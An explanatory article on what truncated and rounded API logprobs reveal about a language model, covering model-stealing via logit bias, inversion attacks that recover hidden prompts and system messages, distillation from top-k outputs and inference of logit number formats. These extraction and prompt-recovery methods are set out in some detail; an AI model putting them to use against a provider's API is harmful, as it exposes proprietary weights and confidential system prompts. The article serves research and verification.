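# How truncated and rounded API outputs limit what can be learned about a language model

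## What an API reveals of a model's next-token probabilities

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Before each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can produce. Most users of a commercial model reach it through an API (application programming interface), a service that takes a prompt over the network and returns text, sometimes with a handful of these probabilities but often with none.

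A handful of next-token probabilities can be enough to reveal things that the provider keeps secret. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) recovered the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, through the public API for under $20. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) presented a very similar method at the same time and noted that customers could also use it to check whether a provider is serving the model it claims to. How well either use works depends on how many probabilities the API returns and how precisely it reports them.

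### From hidden state to logprob

To predict the next token, the body of the network converts the prompt into a vector of d numbers called the hidden state, where d is the model's hidden dimension. The last layer is a matrix W with d columns and v rows, one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by the hidden state gives each token an unnormalized score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the token. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden dimension. For LLaMA, Meta's family of open models, Carlini and colleagues give v = 32,000 and values of d from 4,096 to 8,192, and they put GPT-4's vocabulary at about 100,000.

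The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and then divides by the total. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, then

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), summed over all v tokens.

APIs usually report the natural logarithm of the probability, the logprob, which works out to

ln pᵢ = zᵢ − ln Z.

A logprob of 0 means a probability of 1, and less likely tokens have more negative logprobs. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains that the logprob of a sequence is the sum of its tokens' logprobs.

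As an example, suppose a vocabulary has six tokens, A to F, with logits 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3. Their exponentials sum to Z = 11.660, so ln Z = 2.456.

| Token | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.389 | 0.634 | −0.456 |
| B | 1 | 2.718 | 0.233 | −1.456 |
| C | 0 | 1.000 | 0.086 | −2.456 |
| D | −1 | 0.368 | 0.032 | −3.456 |
| E | −2 | 0.135 | 0.012 | −4.456 |
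| F | −3 | 0.050 | 0.004 | −5.456 |

Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because each exponential and the total Z grow by the same factor of e¹⁰. In logarithms, zᵢ and ln Z both rise by 10, so their difference stays the same. Finlayson and colleagues describe this geometrically. In the space of logit vectors, softmax maps all points on the same diagonal line to the same probability distribution.

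So a user can't recover the absolute level of the logits from logprobs, even with all v of them. Logprobs do preserve the gap between any two tokens' logits. In the example, A's logprob is 1 higher than B's, and A's logit is also 1 higher than B's. A user with all v logprobs can set the level by convention, subtracting the average logprob from each (the centered log-ratio transform), which gives 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and so on down to −2.5 in the example. A user with only some of the logprobs can't compute that average and has to measure gaps from a reference token instead.

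### Where information drops out

Token B's logit is a sum of d products, each an entry of the hidden state times the matching entry of B's row in W. The hardware works in a number format of limited precision, possibly as low as 16 or 8 bits in production models, so the logit loses its finer digits. vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, then computes the logprobs in a 32-bit format, which limits further loss of precision but can't restore the lost digits.

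The server then truncates the output, keeping only the k most likely tokens. With k = 2, the response in the example gives log-probabilities for A (−0.456) and B (−1.456) but omits C, D, E and F. Because all probabilities sum to 1, the user can still work out the tail mass, the total probability of the missing tokens, as 1 − 0.634 − 0.233 = 0.133. But the user can't tell how the four hidden tokens share that 0.133, because the response would look the same whether C held nearly all of it or each token held 0.033. In a real vocabulary, the hidden tokens number in the tens of thousands.

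The provider may also round the numbers when it writes the response. With two decimals, B's logprob goes from −1.456 to −1.46, and the probability that a user computes from it goes from 0.2331 to 0.2322. However, the number of printed digits is a poor guide to the real precision. The sample responses in OpenAI's guide show logprobs of −0.028133942 and −4.278134 for the two most likely answers to one question. These differ by 4.25, which is a multiple of 0.125. So are all the other gaps in the guide's lists of alternatives, to within the last printed digit, including one gap of exactly zero. Since gaps between logprobs equal gaps between logits, the server appears to have rounded the logits coarsely before the softmax.

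Sampling discards the most information about the probabilities. The server draws one token at random according to the probabilities, and the text contains only the token drawn. Token B is drawn about 23% of the time. A user who can repeat the request can estimate the probabilities by counting how often each token appears, but this is slow. In 1,000 draws, token C will appear about 86 times, give or take 9, and token F about 4 times, give or take 2.

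### What logit bias and temperature do

Some APIs let the user change the logits. Logit bias adds a chosen number to the logits of chosen tokens. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat API, gives a range of −100 to 100 and states that −100 should ban a token and 100 should make it the only one selected. If a user adds 5 to D's logit, it rises from −1 to 4, D's probability rises from 0.032 to 0.829, and A's probability falls to 0.112. The gaps between the other five tokens' log-probabilities don't change.

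Whether the bias shows up in the reported logprobs depends on whether the server applies it before or after computing them. In the APIs that Carlini and colleagues attacked, the server added the bias before computing and truncating the logprobs, so the k = 2 response would now list D, which was previously hidden, at −0.188 and A at −2.188. By default, current versions of vLLM compute the logprobs before applying the bias, so the top-2 list still shows A and B with their old values, and the bias affects only which token the server draws.

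The server divides every logit by the temperature T before the draw, which scales all the gaps between logits by the same factor. At T = 0.5 the gaps double and A's probability rises to 0.865, while at T = 2 they halve and it drops to 0.414. As T approaches 0, the draw turns into greedy selection, where the server always takes the most likely token.

The order of operations also matters for temperature, and vLLM has changed it. Its older engine computed logprobs after applying temperature and other adjustments, while the newer one computes them before, unless the operator chooses another mode. For a request at T = 0.5, the older engine gives A a logprob of −0.145 and the newer one gives −0.456. Someone who monitors a service through its logprobs could easily mistake this upgrade for a change of model.

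### Four levels of access

The table sorts APIs by what they return at each step. Its last column shows the case where the server has drawn token A.

| Level of access | Returned at each step | In the six-token example |
|---|---|---|
| All logprobs | the logprobs of all v tokens | all six values |
| Top-k logprobs | the k most likely tokens with their logprobs | A −0.456, B −1.456 (k = 2) |
| Chosen token's logprob only | the drawn token with its logprob | A −0.456 |
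| Text only | the drawn token | A |

Anyone who runs vLLM on their own machine can get the first level by setting one parameter to −1. But in 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose API returned the complete logit vector. Finlayson and colleagues give size as one likely reason, since a vocabulary of 100,000 at four bytes per number comes to 400 kilobytes for every generated token. They suspect that providers also want to prevent abuse, because full outputs make it easier to distill a model, or train a cheaper one to imitate it.

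The second level is the usual compromise. OpenAI caps k at 20 for models that support the option. *What do your logits know? (2026)* found that even 20 values out of 100,000 reveal a good deal about the input. Probes (small classifiers) trained on the top 20 values alone recovered attributes of the input at better than chance from as few as 100 data points.

The boundary between the second and third levels is blurry in practice, because servers often report the drawn token's logprob even when the token is outside the top k. vLLM always includes it, so a request for k logprobs can return k + 1. Google Cloud lists chosen candidates separately from top candidates and notes that a chosen candidate may not be among the top ones. If the server in the example draws C and includes its logprob, a k = 2 response holds three values, and the tail mass shrinks from 0.133 to 0.047. OpenAI's reference describes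 a stricter rule, under which the API returns a placeholder, −9999.0, instead of the real logprob for a drawn token outside the top 20.

One number per step still reveals far more than text alone. At the third level, a user learns F's probability as exactly as the server reports it the first time F appears, which takes about 234 draws on average. At the text-only level, one appearance in 234 draws gives only a very rough estimate. OpenAI's API returns only text unless the request asks for logprobs.

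Logit bias is independent of these levels, since an API may offer it with or without logprobs. Carlini and colleagues treat the two cases as separate targets and use a different attack for each.

### Truncated reports and truncated sampling

"Top-k" can mean a limit on which logprobs the server reports or a limit on which tokens it may sample. In vLLM, users set the two limits independently, with "logprobs" for reporting and "top_k" for sampling.

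Top-k sampling with k = 2 removes C to F from the draw and rescales the probabilities of A and B to 0.731 and 0.269, so that they sum to 1. Reporting only the top two logprobs doesn't change the sampling. C still comes up in 8.6% of draws, but the user doesn't learn how likely it was.

In top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, the server selects tokens from most to least likely until their combined probability is at least p. With p = 0.9, A and B total only 0.867, so the server also keeps C and drops D, E and F.

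Both kinds of truncation apply when a server reports logprobs after it has cut down the sampling distribution. Under top-k sampling with k = 2, vLLM's default mode reports A at −0.456 and B at −1.456. In the mode that reports processed values, the same request returns −0.313 and −1.313. The gap is 1 in both modes because rescaling adds the same constant to each remaining logprob. But the two processed probabilities sum to 1, so a user who took them for the model's own distribution would conclude that it had no tail. Anyone who compares word frequencies in the generated text with reported logprobs needs to know whether the logprobs describe the model's original distribution or the truncated one.

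### Extraction and verification

Extraction means learning a model's hidden parameters, architecture or behaviour from its outputs. Carlini and colleagues call the attacker's goal accuracy if the copy only needs to perform as well as the original on some set of tasks, and fidelity if it must give the same outputs on every input. They pursue fidelity, but only for the last layer. The hidden dimension alone is informative because it often correlates with the total number of parameters.

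Verification means using a model's outputs to identify the model, or to check whether it is the one the provider claims to serve. A customer may suspect that the provider has updated a model without notice, or the developers of an open model may suspect that a company is selling their model as its own.

Logprobs can help an attacker extract a model's weights and help a user verify which model an API is serving because, for a fixed prompt and apart from noise, they depend only on the weights. Anything in them that helps the attacker infer the weights can also differ between two models with different weights. Verification is easier because the verifier only needs to notice a mismatch with a reference, such as logprobs saved last month or a private copy of the model, while the attacker has to work back from the logprobs to the weights.

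Suppose the provider replaces the six-token model with one that differs only in C's logit, which rises from 0 to 0.5. C is not in the k = 2 response, but it contributes to Z, so the reported values for A and B fall from −0.456 and −1.456 to −0.510 and −1.510, and the verifier detects the change. The extractor can compute that the tail mass has risen from 0.133 to 0.179, but cannot tell which hidden token is responsible. A text-only user at temperature 0 gets A from both models and sees no difference. If the replacement instead swaps the logits of C and D, Z stays the same, so the k = 2 response is identical and neither the verifier nor the extractor can detect the swap from that prompt.

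## What the top k probabilities leave unknown

In the six-token model, many changes to the hidden tokens, such as swapping C and D, leave a k = 2 response the same. But the response still limits what the hidden probabilities can be. The limits below assume exact logprobs, and rounding loosens them a little.

### What the response fixes

A top-k response gives the probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₖ of the k most likely tokens. The hidden tokens have a total probability of r = 1 − (p₁ + … + pₖ), called the tail mass, and each has a probability of at most pₖ.

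Together, the ceiling and the tail mass set a minimum on how many tokens share the tail. If an API has k = 20 and v = 200,000, and a response has p₂₀ = 0.0005 and r = 0.01, at least 20 hidden tokens must share the 0.01, because none can have a probability above 0.0005. All 199,980 hidden tokens could also share it equally, at about 0.00000005 each, and the response would be the same. In the six-token example, the ceiling (0.233) is higher than the whole tail mass (0.133), so it doesn't restrict how the hidden tokens share the tail.

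A tail mass of 0.01 is realistic for open-ended text. For *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, Sneiderman (2026) generated 140 completions on self-hosted models and recorded 1,000 logprobs at each step. At k = 20, about one token in five had a tail mass above 0.01. For multiple-choice questions, the tail mass was about 100 times smaller, and the calibration error (the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy) was the same with 5 logprobs as with 99,000. These measurements come from one developer and have not been peer reviewed, but they fit what one would expect, since a model choosing between four letters should put little probability on other tokens.

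### How far apart two matching models can be

Suppose models P and Q agree on every number in a top-k response. How different can they be?

The total variation distance between P and Q is half the sum of the absolute differences between their token probabilities. It equals the most that P and Q differ on the probability of any set of tokens. The k listed tokens add nothing to the sum because they have the same probabilities in P and Q. The remaining probabilities add up to r in each, so their differences total at most 2r, and the distance is at most r. It reaches r when the two tails don't overlap. If r = 0.01, for example, this happens when P spreads that probability over 20 hidden tokens and Q spreads it over 20 others. P and Q can then differ by at most one percentage point on the probability that the next token is a verb, a digit or a swear word.

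KL divergence has no such limit. It is the average of ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over tokens drawn from P, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two models' probabilities for token i:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The listed tokens again add nothing, since ln 1 = 0. But a hidden token with pᵢ = 0.0005 adds 0.0005 × ln(0.0005/qᵢ), which grows slowly but without limit as qᵢ approaches zero. If P's tail is entirely on tokens that are 22,000 times less likely under Q (a factor of e¹⁰), the divergence is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 nats, the unit for information measured with natural logarithms. Reaching 1 nat would take a factor of e¹⁰⁰. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the divergence between two real models is always finite. But if a user fills in zeros for the hidden tokens, the reconstruction has infinite KL divergence from the original, even though its total variation distance is only r.

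Many people use entropy, the average of −ln pᵢ, to measure how uncertain a model is. The listed tokens' share of it follows directly from the response. For the tail's share, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ over the hidden tokens, the response gives only a range:

- Every hidden probability is at most pₖ, so every −ln pᵢ is at least ln(1/pₖ). The tail's share is therefore at least r·ln(1/pₖ).
- Entropy is highest when all v − k hidden tokens are equally likely, with probability r/(v − k) each. The tail's share is therefore at most r·ln((v − k)/r).

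With k = 20, v = 200,000, r = 0.01 and p₂₀ = 0.0005, the tail contributes between 0.01 × ln 2,000 = 0.076 nats and 0.01 × ln 19,998,000 = 0.168 nats. So 1% of the probability leaves the entropy uncertain by 0.092 nats. When r is smaller than pₖ, a single token could hold the entire tail, and the lower limit rises to r·ln(1/r). The six-token model at k = 2 is an example of this case, and its tail contributes between 0.269 and 0.453 nats, with a true value of 0.395.

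### OpenAI's −9999 placeholder

When the server draws a token from the tail, OpenAI's API returns −9999.0 instead of the token's logprob. Statisticians call this a censored value because the user learns only that the true logprob lies below some limit.

A token reported with the placeholder −9999 may not be all that unlikely, although *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob*, a page in the documentation for OpenAI's Java library, says the placeholder means the token is very unlikely. In *Logprob Value of -9999 in API Responses*, a March 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user posted the logprobs for a poem. After "Whispers of forgotten dreams", the server drew "are" and reported its logprob as −9999. The 20 alternatives listed with it range from "softly" at −1.519 to "echo" at −5.769. These values show only that the probability of "are" is at most e^−5.769, or 0.0031, so it could be nearly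 as likely as "echo" or a thousand times less likely.

The same list shows how much can stay unknown when the distribution is flat. The 20 probabilities sum to 0.945, so at least 18 hidden tokens share the remaining 0.055. The listed tokens contribute 2.167 nats of entropy. With a vocabulary of 200,000, the hidden tokens add between 0.316 and 0.829 nats, so the total is between 2.48 and 3.00 nats.

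If software treats −9999 as a real logprob, one placeholder in a 100-token text lowers the average logprob by about 100. Leaving the token out is also wrong, because it removes the tokens with the lowest probabilities and makes the text look more predictable than it was. The sound option is to use pₖ as an upper limit for the missing probability and report the result as a bound. At temperature 1, the server draws a hidden token with probability r, the tail mass, so a tail mass of 0.01 at every step means about one placeholder per 100 tokens. Another user in the thread had also seen −9999 on JSON brackets and colons, so some of the early placeholders may have come from a fault rather than from rare tokens.

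### Why rare outputs are the hardest case

Without a logprob, a user has to estimate a token's probability by sampling repeatedly and counting how often the token appears. A token with probability p appears on average once every 1/p draws. For "are", that is about 320 draws if its probability is at the upper bound of 0.0031, and a million draws if its probability is one in a million.

A single appearance also gives only a rough estimate of a token's probability p. After 1/p draws there is still a 37% chance that the token hasn't appeared, and it takes about 3/p draws to bring that below 5%. An estimate with a relative standard error of 10% needs about 100 appearances, or 100/p draws, which is 100 million for a one-in-a-million token. If a token never appears in N draws, the user can say with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3/N. If the 20th-highest probability, p₂₀,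 is 0.0005, the first response already shows that no unlisted token has a higher probability than that, while sampling would take about 6,000 draws without an appearance to establish the same limit with 95% confidence.

The probability of a whole sentence is harder to learn, because it is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens and shrinks with every word. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, needed such probabilities to estimate how often Claude models would give harmful instructions. They note that logprobs give the probability of a specific output in a single forward pass (one run of the network over the text), whereas repeated sampling takes much more computation. But this requires the logprob of every token in the sentence, including the unlikely ones. A user with top-k logprobs can multiply along the sentence only until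 a token falls outside the list, and after that can only put an upper limit on the sentence's probability.

Even with full logprobs, nobody can test every prompt. Jones and colleagues therefore measured the probability of a harmful output for each query in a small set and extrapolated from the ten largest values. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse tests.

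A related problem is estimating how often a random prompt produces a particular token when the server always picks the most likely one. In this setting, a token is rare because few prompts produce it, rather than because it is rarely drawn for a given prompt. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two approaches on small models. Importance sampling searches for prompts that trigger the output, then corrects for the bias the search introduces. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's logits and extends it into the tail. Importance sampling did better, and both beat plain sampling.

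However, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that for the rarest outputs, the search often finds no triggering prompt and returns an estimate of zero. They studied probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, using a method that splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if each of nine steps has a probability of one in ten, the probabilities multiply to one in a billion. Their method beat the best earlier one on two of three small models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, and nearly tied with it on the third. All of these methods need the model's gradients or internal activations, so someone with only API access can't use them.

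### The cost for distillation

Distillation is one way to see how much the missing tail matters in practice. A student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities at each position of a training text, usually by minimizing the KL divergence from teacher to student. Storing every probability for a trillion tokens with Llama 3's vocabulary takes 128 petabytes, according to *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025). Developers have therefore tried keeping only the top k, which is also all that an API customer would get.

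Training a student with KL divergence on only the top k probabilities treats the missing ones as zero. Let tᵢ be the teacher's probability for token i and sᵢ the student's. With the full distribution, the gradient on the student's logit i is sᵢ − tᵢ, which is zero when the student matches the teacher. Anshumann and colleagues show that with only the top k, the gradient becomes (1 − r)sᵢ − tᵢ for listed tokens and (1 − r)sᵢ for hidden ones, where r is the hidden tokens' total probability. Training therefore pushes the listed probabilities towards tᵢ/(1 − r), which is too high, and the hidden ones towards zero. A student of the six-token model at k = 2 would learn 0.731 for A and 0.269 for B instead of 0.634 and 0.233, and zero for C to F.

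They measured the damage by training students with 300 million parameters on web text, using a teacher with 3 billion. The table gives the students' loss (the average of −ln p for the actual next token, so lower is better) and their calibration error. Random sampling is their proposed correction.

| Teacher tokens stored per position | Top-k loss | Top-k calibration error | Random sampling loss | Random sampling calibration error |
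|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.96 | 7.7% | 2.75 | 1.1% |
| 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% | 2.75 | 0.8% |
| 25 | 2.82 | 3.2% | 2.75 | 1.1% |
| 57 | 2.79 | 2.0% | 2.74 | 0.9% |

A student trained without a teacher reached 2.81, and one trained on the teacher's full distribution reached 2.75. So a student trained naively on 25 or fewer probabilities did worse than one trained without a teacher. OpenAI's limit of 20 falls in this range.

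Much of this damage comes from setting the missing probabilities to zero, which a user can avoid without extra data. One repair adds a "ghost token" that stands for the whole tail, so the student learns the correct total tail probability r but not how to divide it among tokens. At k = 50, this lowered the loss from 2.80 to 2.77. Spreading r evenly over the vocabulary fixed the calibration but raised the loss to 2.85, because real tails are far from even. The best simple repair gave r to the token that actually came next in the training text. At k = 20, it lowered the loss from 2.83 to 2.76 and closed 73% of the gap between training with no teacher and training with the teacher's full distribution.

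Random sampling replaces the top-k list with draws from the teacher's distribution. The program draws 50 tokens at each position, typically about 12 different ones, and records how often each came up. Each record is noisy, but rare tokens appear in proportion to their probability, so the errors cancel out over many positions. The resulting gradient was within 4° of the gradient from the full distribution, compared with 58° for the top 12 tokens.

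In principle, text-only access is enough to collect the same data, since the method needs only draws. But a customer would have to pay for 50 draws at each position, or 500 billion draws for the 10 billion training tokens in this experiment, whereas someone who runs the teacher can take all 50 from a single forward pass.

A larger experiment, with Llama 3 8B as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, had mixed results. The student's loss was 2.37 with no teacher, 2.50 with the top 12 and 2.35 with random sampling. The student trained on the top 12 scored higher than the one with no teacher on standard benchmarks (56.6 against 55.6), but lower when another model judged its answers to instructions (58.0 against 60.2). In the previous section's terms, truncation harms fidelity more than accuracy, so a student trained on the top k can learn some of the teacher's skills while getting its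 probabilities badly wrong.

### The cost for prompt recovery

Many applications put a hidden prompt before the user's text. The next-token probabilities depend on all the preceding text, so they contain some information about the hidden prompt.

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, found that many traces of earlier words are in the tail of the next-token distribution. They took 100 passages from Wikipedia, replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym and compared the model's next-token distributions before and after. The further back the replaced word was, the closer the KL divergence came to zero. But differences remained when they compared the probabilities bit by bit at 16-bit precision. KL divergence gives most weight to likely tokens, and these differences were among the unlikely ones.

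They then trained an inverter, a model that takes all 32,000 probabilities from a single step of Llama 2 7B and outputs the prompt. Their dataset contained 2.33 million prompts. On prompts held out from training, the inverter recovered 26.6% word for word for Llama 2 7B and 23.4% for its chat version. An inverter given only generated text recovered none exactly.

To see which probabilities mattered, Morris and colleagues kept only the top k and replaced the rest with an average value, for k from 1 to 32,000. The top k were more useful than a random k, but reconstruction stayed poor unless they kept almost the entire distribution. Truncation may be a weaker defence than this result suggests, because the test appears to have used an inverter trained on full distributions, and one trained on short lists might do better. The probes in *What do your logits know?* recovered some attributes of the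 input from the top 20 alone, though attributes are much easier to recover than exact wording.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, doubled the recovery rate by using many steps instead of one. Parts of a prompt may influence the output only later in the answer, so later steps add new evidence. Feeding all v logprobs (32,000 or more) per step into an inverter would be unwieldy, but slightly more than d of them can represent the full set, for reasons given in a later section. The table shows the share of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each method recovered exactly.

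| Method | Input to the inverter | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier text-based method | generated text only | 21.1% |
| Morris and colleagues | all logprobs, 1 step | 23.4% |
| Nazir and colleagues | about d logprobs, 1 step | 24.3% |
| Nazir and colleagues | about d logprobs, 16 steps | 40.5% |
| Nazir and colleagues | about d logprobs, 64 steps | 51.1% |

On a separate set of coding prompts, the 64-step inverter recovered 60.5% and the text-based method recovered 16.9%. The text-based results show that withholding every logprob doesn't prevent prompts from being recovered.

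The gains shrink outside these conditions. A 32-step version recovered 32.6% of prompts to Llama 3 Instruct. System messages, the hidden instructions that a developer would most want to protect, were much harder to recover. The 64-step inverter's token overlap score (F1) was 38 on one collection of system messages, compared with 89 on ordinary prompts. An inverter trained on Llama 2 also transferred poorly to Mistral 7B, where the text-based method did better.

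This attack doesn't work with only a top-20 list, because the inverter needs the logprobs of the same few thousand tokens at every step, and most of them are outside the top 20. An attacker has to retrieve those with logit bias. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues estimate that one step takes about 4,600 logprobs instead of all 100,277. At that rate, 64 steps would take about 294,000 for a single prompt.

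## Rounding, number formats and run-to-run noise

Even the logprobs inside the top k aren't exact. Four separate things can make a returned logprob differ from the value that perfect arithmetic on the original model would give.

| Source of error | What happens | Effect on the response |
|---|---|---|
| Weight quantization | The provider stores the model's weights in fewer bits, often 8 or 4 | The logits are those of a slightly different model, and stay the same from request to request |
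| Logit format | The server computes the logits in a format that can hold only certain values | Every logit moves to the nearest of those values before the softmax |
| Output rounding | The server shortens each logprob when it writes the response | The returned numbers lose digits, but the sampling doesn't change |
| Run-to-run noise | Small arithmetic errors vary with the server's load and hardware | Identical requests return different logprobs |

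Output rounding is the simplest source of error. When logprobs are rounded to two decimals, each is off by at most 0.005, and each probability by at most about 0.5% of its value. That hardly matters for a single token, but it can make an estimate of the tail mass, the total probability of the unlisted tokens, unreliable. If the listed probabilities sum to 0.99, the sum could be off by about 0.005, so the true tail mass could be anywhere from about 0.005 to 0.015.

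APIs that return 32-bit numbers have the same problem on a much smaller scale. In one list in the forum thread *Logprob Value of -9999 in API Responses*, the top token has a logprob of 0.000000, which means a probability of 1, and 19 other tokens have logprobs of −23.375 or lower. The probabilities therefore add up to slightly more than 1, which makes the calculated tail mass negative.

Rounding the logits works differently because the softmax comes afterwards, so all v probabilities still sum to 1. If the server also draws the next token from the rounded logits, the probabilities it reports are the ones it uses. The user loses the finer values that more precise arithmetic would have produced.

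### How coarse the logits are

A computer stores a floating-point number as a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The exponent selects a range between two neighbouring powers of 2, such as 16 to 32, and the mantissa selects a position within that range. A mantissa of m bits divides each range into 2ᵐ equal steps. BF16, a 16-bit format common in training and serving, has 7 mantissa bits, so it divides the range from 16 to 32 into 128 steps of 0.125. The quantization step doubles with each higher range, so it is 0.0625 for logits between 8 and 16, and 0.25 for logits between 32 and 64.

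BF16 and FP16 both have 16 bits, but BF16 uses more of them for the exponent and fewer for the mantissa. BF16 can therefore hold numbers as large as FP32 can, but the gaps between them are much larger than in FP32. FP8 has two common variants, E4M3 and E5M2, named after their numbers of exponent and mantissa bits.

Rounding moves a logit by at most half a step. The next table shows how much this can change a token's exponential, exp(zᵢ), and the ratio of two tokens' exponentials when their logits move in opposite directions.

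| Format | Mantissa bits | Step between 16 and 32 | Largest change to one exponential | Largest change to a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 0.000002 | 0.0001% | 0.0002% |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.0156 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.125 | 6% | 13% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 3 | 2 | a factor of 2.7 | a factor of 7.4 |

For BF16, half a step is 0.0625, and e^0.0625 = 1.064. A full step is 0.125, and e^0.125 = 1.133. Two tokens with logits of 18.93 and 18.95 have probabilities that differ by 2%, but the first logit rounds down to 18.875 and the second rounds up to 19, so the probabilities can end up 13% apart. Logits of 18.82 and 18.93 both round to 18.875, so the two tokens appear equally likely, although the second is 12% more likely. This explains the exact ties in OpenAI's sample responses.

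### Inferring the format from 20 logprobs

Rounding logits hides their exact values, but it also leaves a pattern that reveals how the provider serves the model. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2026) use this pattern to work out the logits' number format from a single response.

Each logprob is a logit minus ln Z. A typical server produces logits in a coarse format, such as BF16, but computes and subtracts ln Z in FP32. The subtraction shifts every value by the same amount, off the grid of values that the coarse format can represent. If a single shift moves all the returned logprobs back onto the BF16 grid, the logits were probably in BF16.

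A list that a user posted in the forum thread shows the pattern. For one token of a reply, GPT-4o mini returned these five logprobs:

−0.018826, −4.018826, −8.018826, −8.768826, −8.893826.

Coarse logits and a fine ln Z produce the repeated final digits that the user took as a sign that OpenAI was tampering with the values. Adding 0.018826 to the reported values gives 0, −4, −8, −8.75 and −8.875. Adding another 25 gives 25, 21, 17, 16.25 and 16.125, all of which BF16 can represent exactly.

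Five logprobs aren't enough to identify the number format, though. Adding 8 instead of 25 gives 8, 4, 0, −0.75 and −0.875, and even E5M2, the coarser FP8 format, can represent all five. Such coincidences are rarer in longer lists. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a BF16 value has about a 1 in 32 chance of also being an E5M2 value, so the chance that 20 BF16 values all are is around 10⁻³⁰.

A search through every possible FP32 shift would mean trying over four billion values, which takes hours. Their method is faster because BF16 has only 65,536 possible values:

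1. The first logit must be one of those values, so at most 65,536 shifts could be right.
2. For each shift, the program checks whether the other logprobs also land on BF16 values. It allows an error of 0.00001, since the FP32 subtraction itself rounds a little.
3. If at least one shift passes for all 20 logprobs, the logits fit BF16.

The program runs this test on the formats from coarsest to finest (E5M2, E4M3, BF16, FP16) and stops at the first that fits. If none fits, it reports FP32. The search takes milliseconds.

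To check the method, they rounded the logits of GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, to each format and ran the search on 100 prompts. The main error was identifying E4M3 as E5M2, which happened on 11% of prompts. In one of these cases, the true logits included 1.625, 0.625, −0.75 and −1. Adding 1.375 to each gives 3, 2, 0.625 and 0.375, which are all E5M2 values, so this response fits both formats. Trying several prompts usually resolves the ambiguity, because one of them eventually produces a logit that E5M2 can't represent.

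They then sent 100 prompts to each of ten commercial models and collected 20 logprobs per prompt.

| Inferred logit format | Prompts that gave this result | Models |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo |
| BF16 | 100% | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini |
| BF16 | 98% | GPT-4.1 nano |
| BF16 | 97% | GPT-4o |

Zhang and colleagues couldn't verify these results independently. The BF16 results are stronger evidence than the FP32 ones, because 20 logits in a finer format are very unlikely to all land on a BF16 grid by accident, whereas the program reports FP32 whenever no other format fits. If a server computes logits in BF16 and then rescales them in FP32, for example to apply a repetition penalty, the logits no longer fall on the BF16 grid and the server looks like an FP32 one. The results describe only the logits. A model with BF16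 logits could have 8-bit weights and use other formats in other layers.

The grid also gives some information about the absolute level of the logits, which cannot be recovered from exact logprobs. In the forum thread's lists for the poem, every gap is a multiple of 0.125. BF16 logits between 8 and 16 would be only 0.0625 apart, so about half of them would fall between the multiples of 0.125. If the poem's logits were in BF16, most were therefore probably at least 16 in absolute value.

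The method needs several logprobs from the same step, so it doesn't work on an API that returns only the chosen token's logprob. Zhang and colleagues point out that a provider could also block it entirely by adding random noise to the logprobs, and that the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer returned logprobs at the time of publication. They consider the leak minor. It is of little use for extracting weights, but a verifier could use it to notice that a provider has silently moved a model to a cheaper format.

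### Causes and size of run-to-run noise

Identical requests can return different logprobs because computers round after every addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which can vary between runs. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, where the next number above 1 is 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the final sum rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half the gap and is rounded away. In FP32, both orders give the same answer.

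A logit is a sum of thousands of products, and the hidden state used to compute it comes from many layers of similar sums. A GPU splits each sum into parts, computes them in parallel, and then adds the results.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI developer Thinking Machines, attributes the noise to changes in batch size. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A different batch size can lead the GPU to split its sums differently. So the same batch would give the same result every time, but a user can't control who else is in the batch. Thinking Machines argues against the common explanation that the noise comes from the GPU's cores finishing in an unpredictable order, because a typical forward pass usually contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first.

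Thinking Machines also published code that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size. According to a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, vLLM produced one unique completion with this code, but the job took 42 seconds instead of 26.

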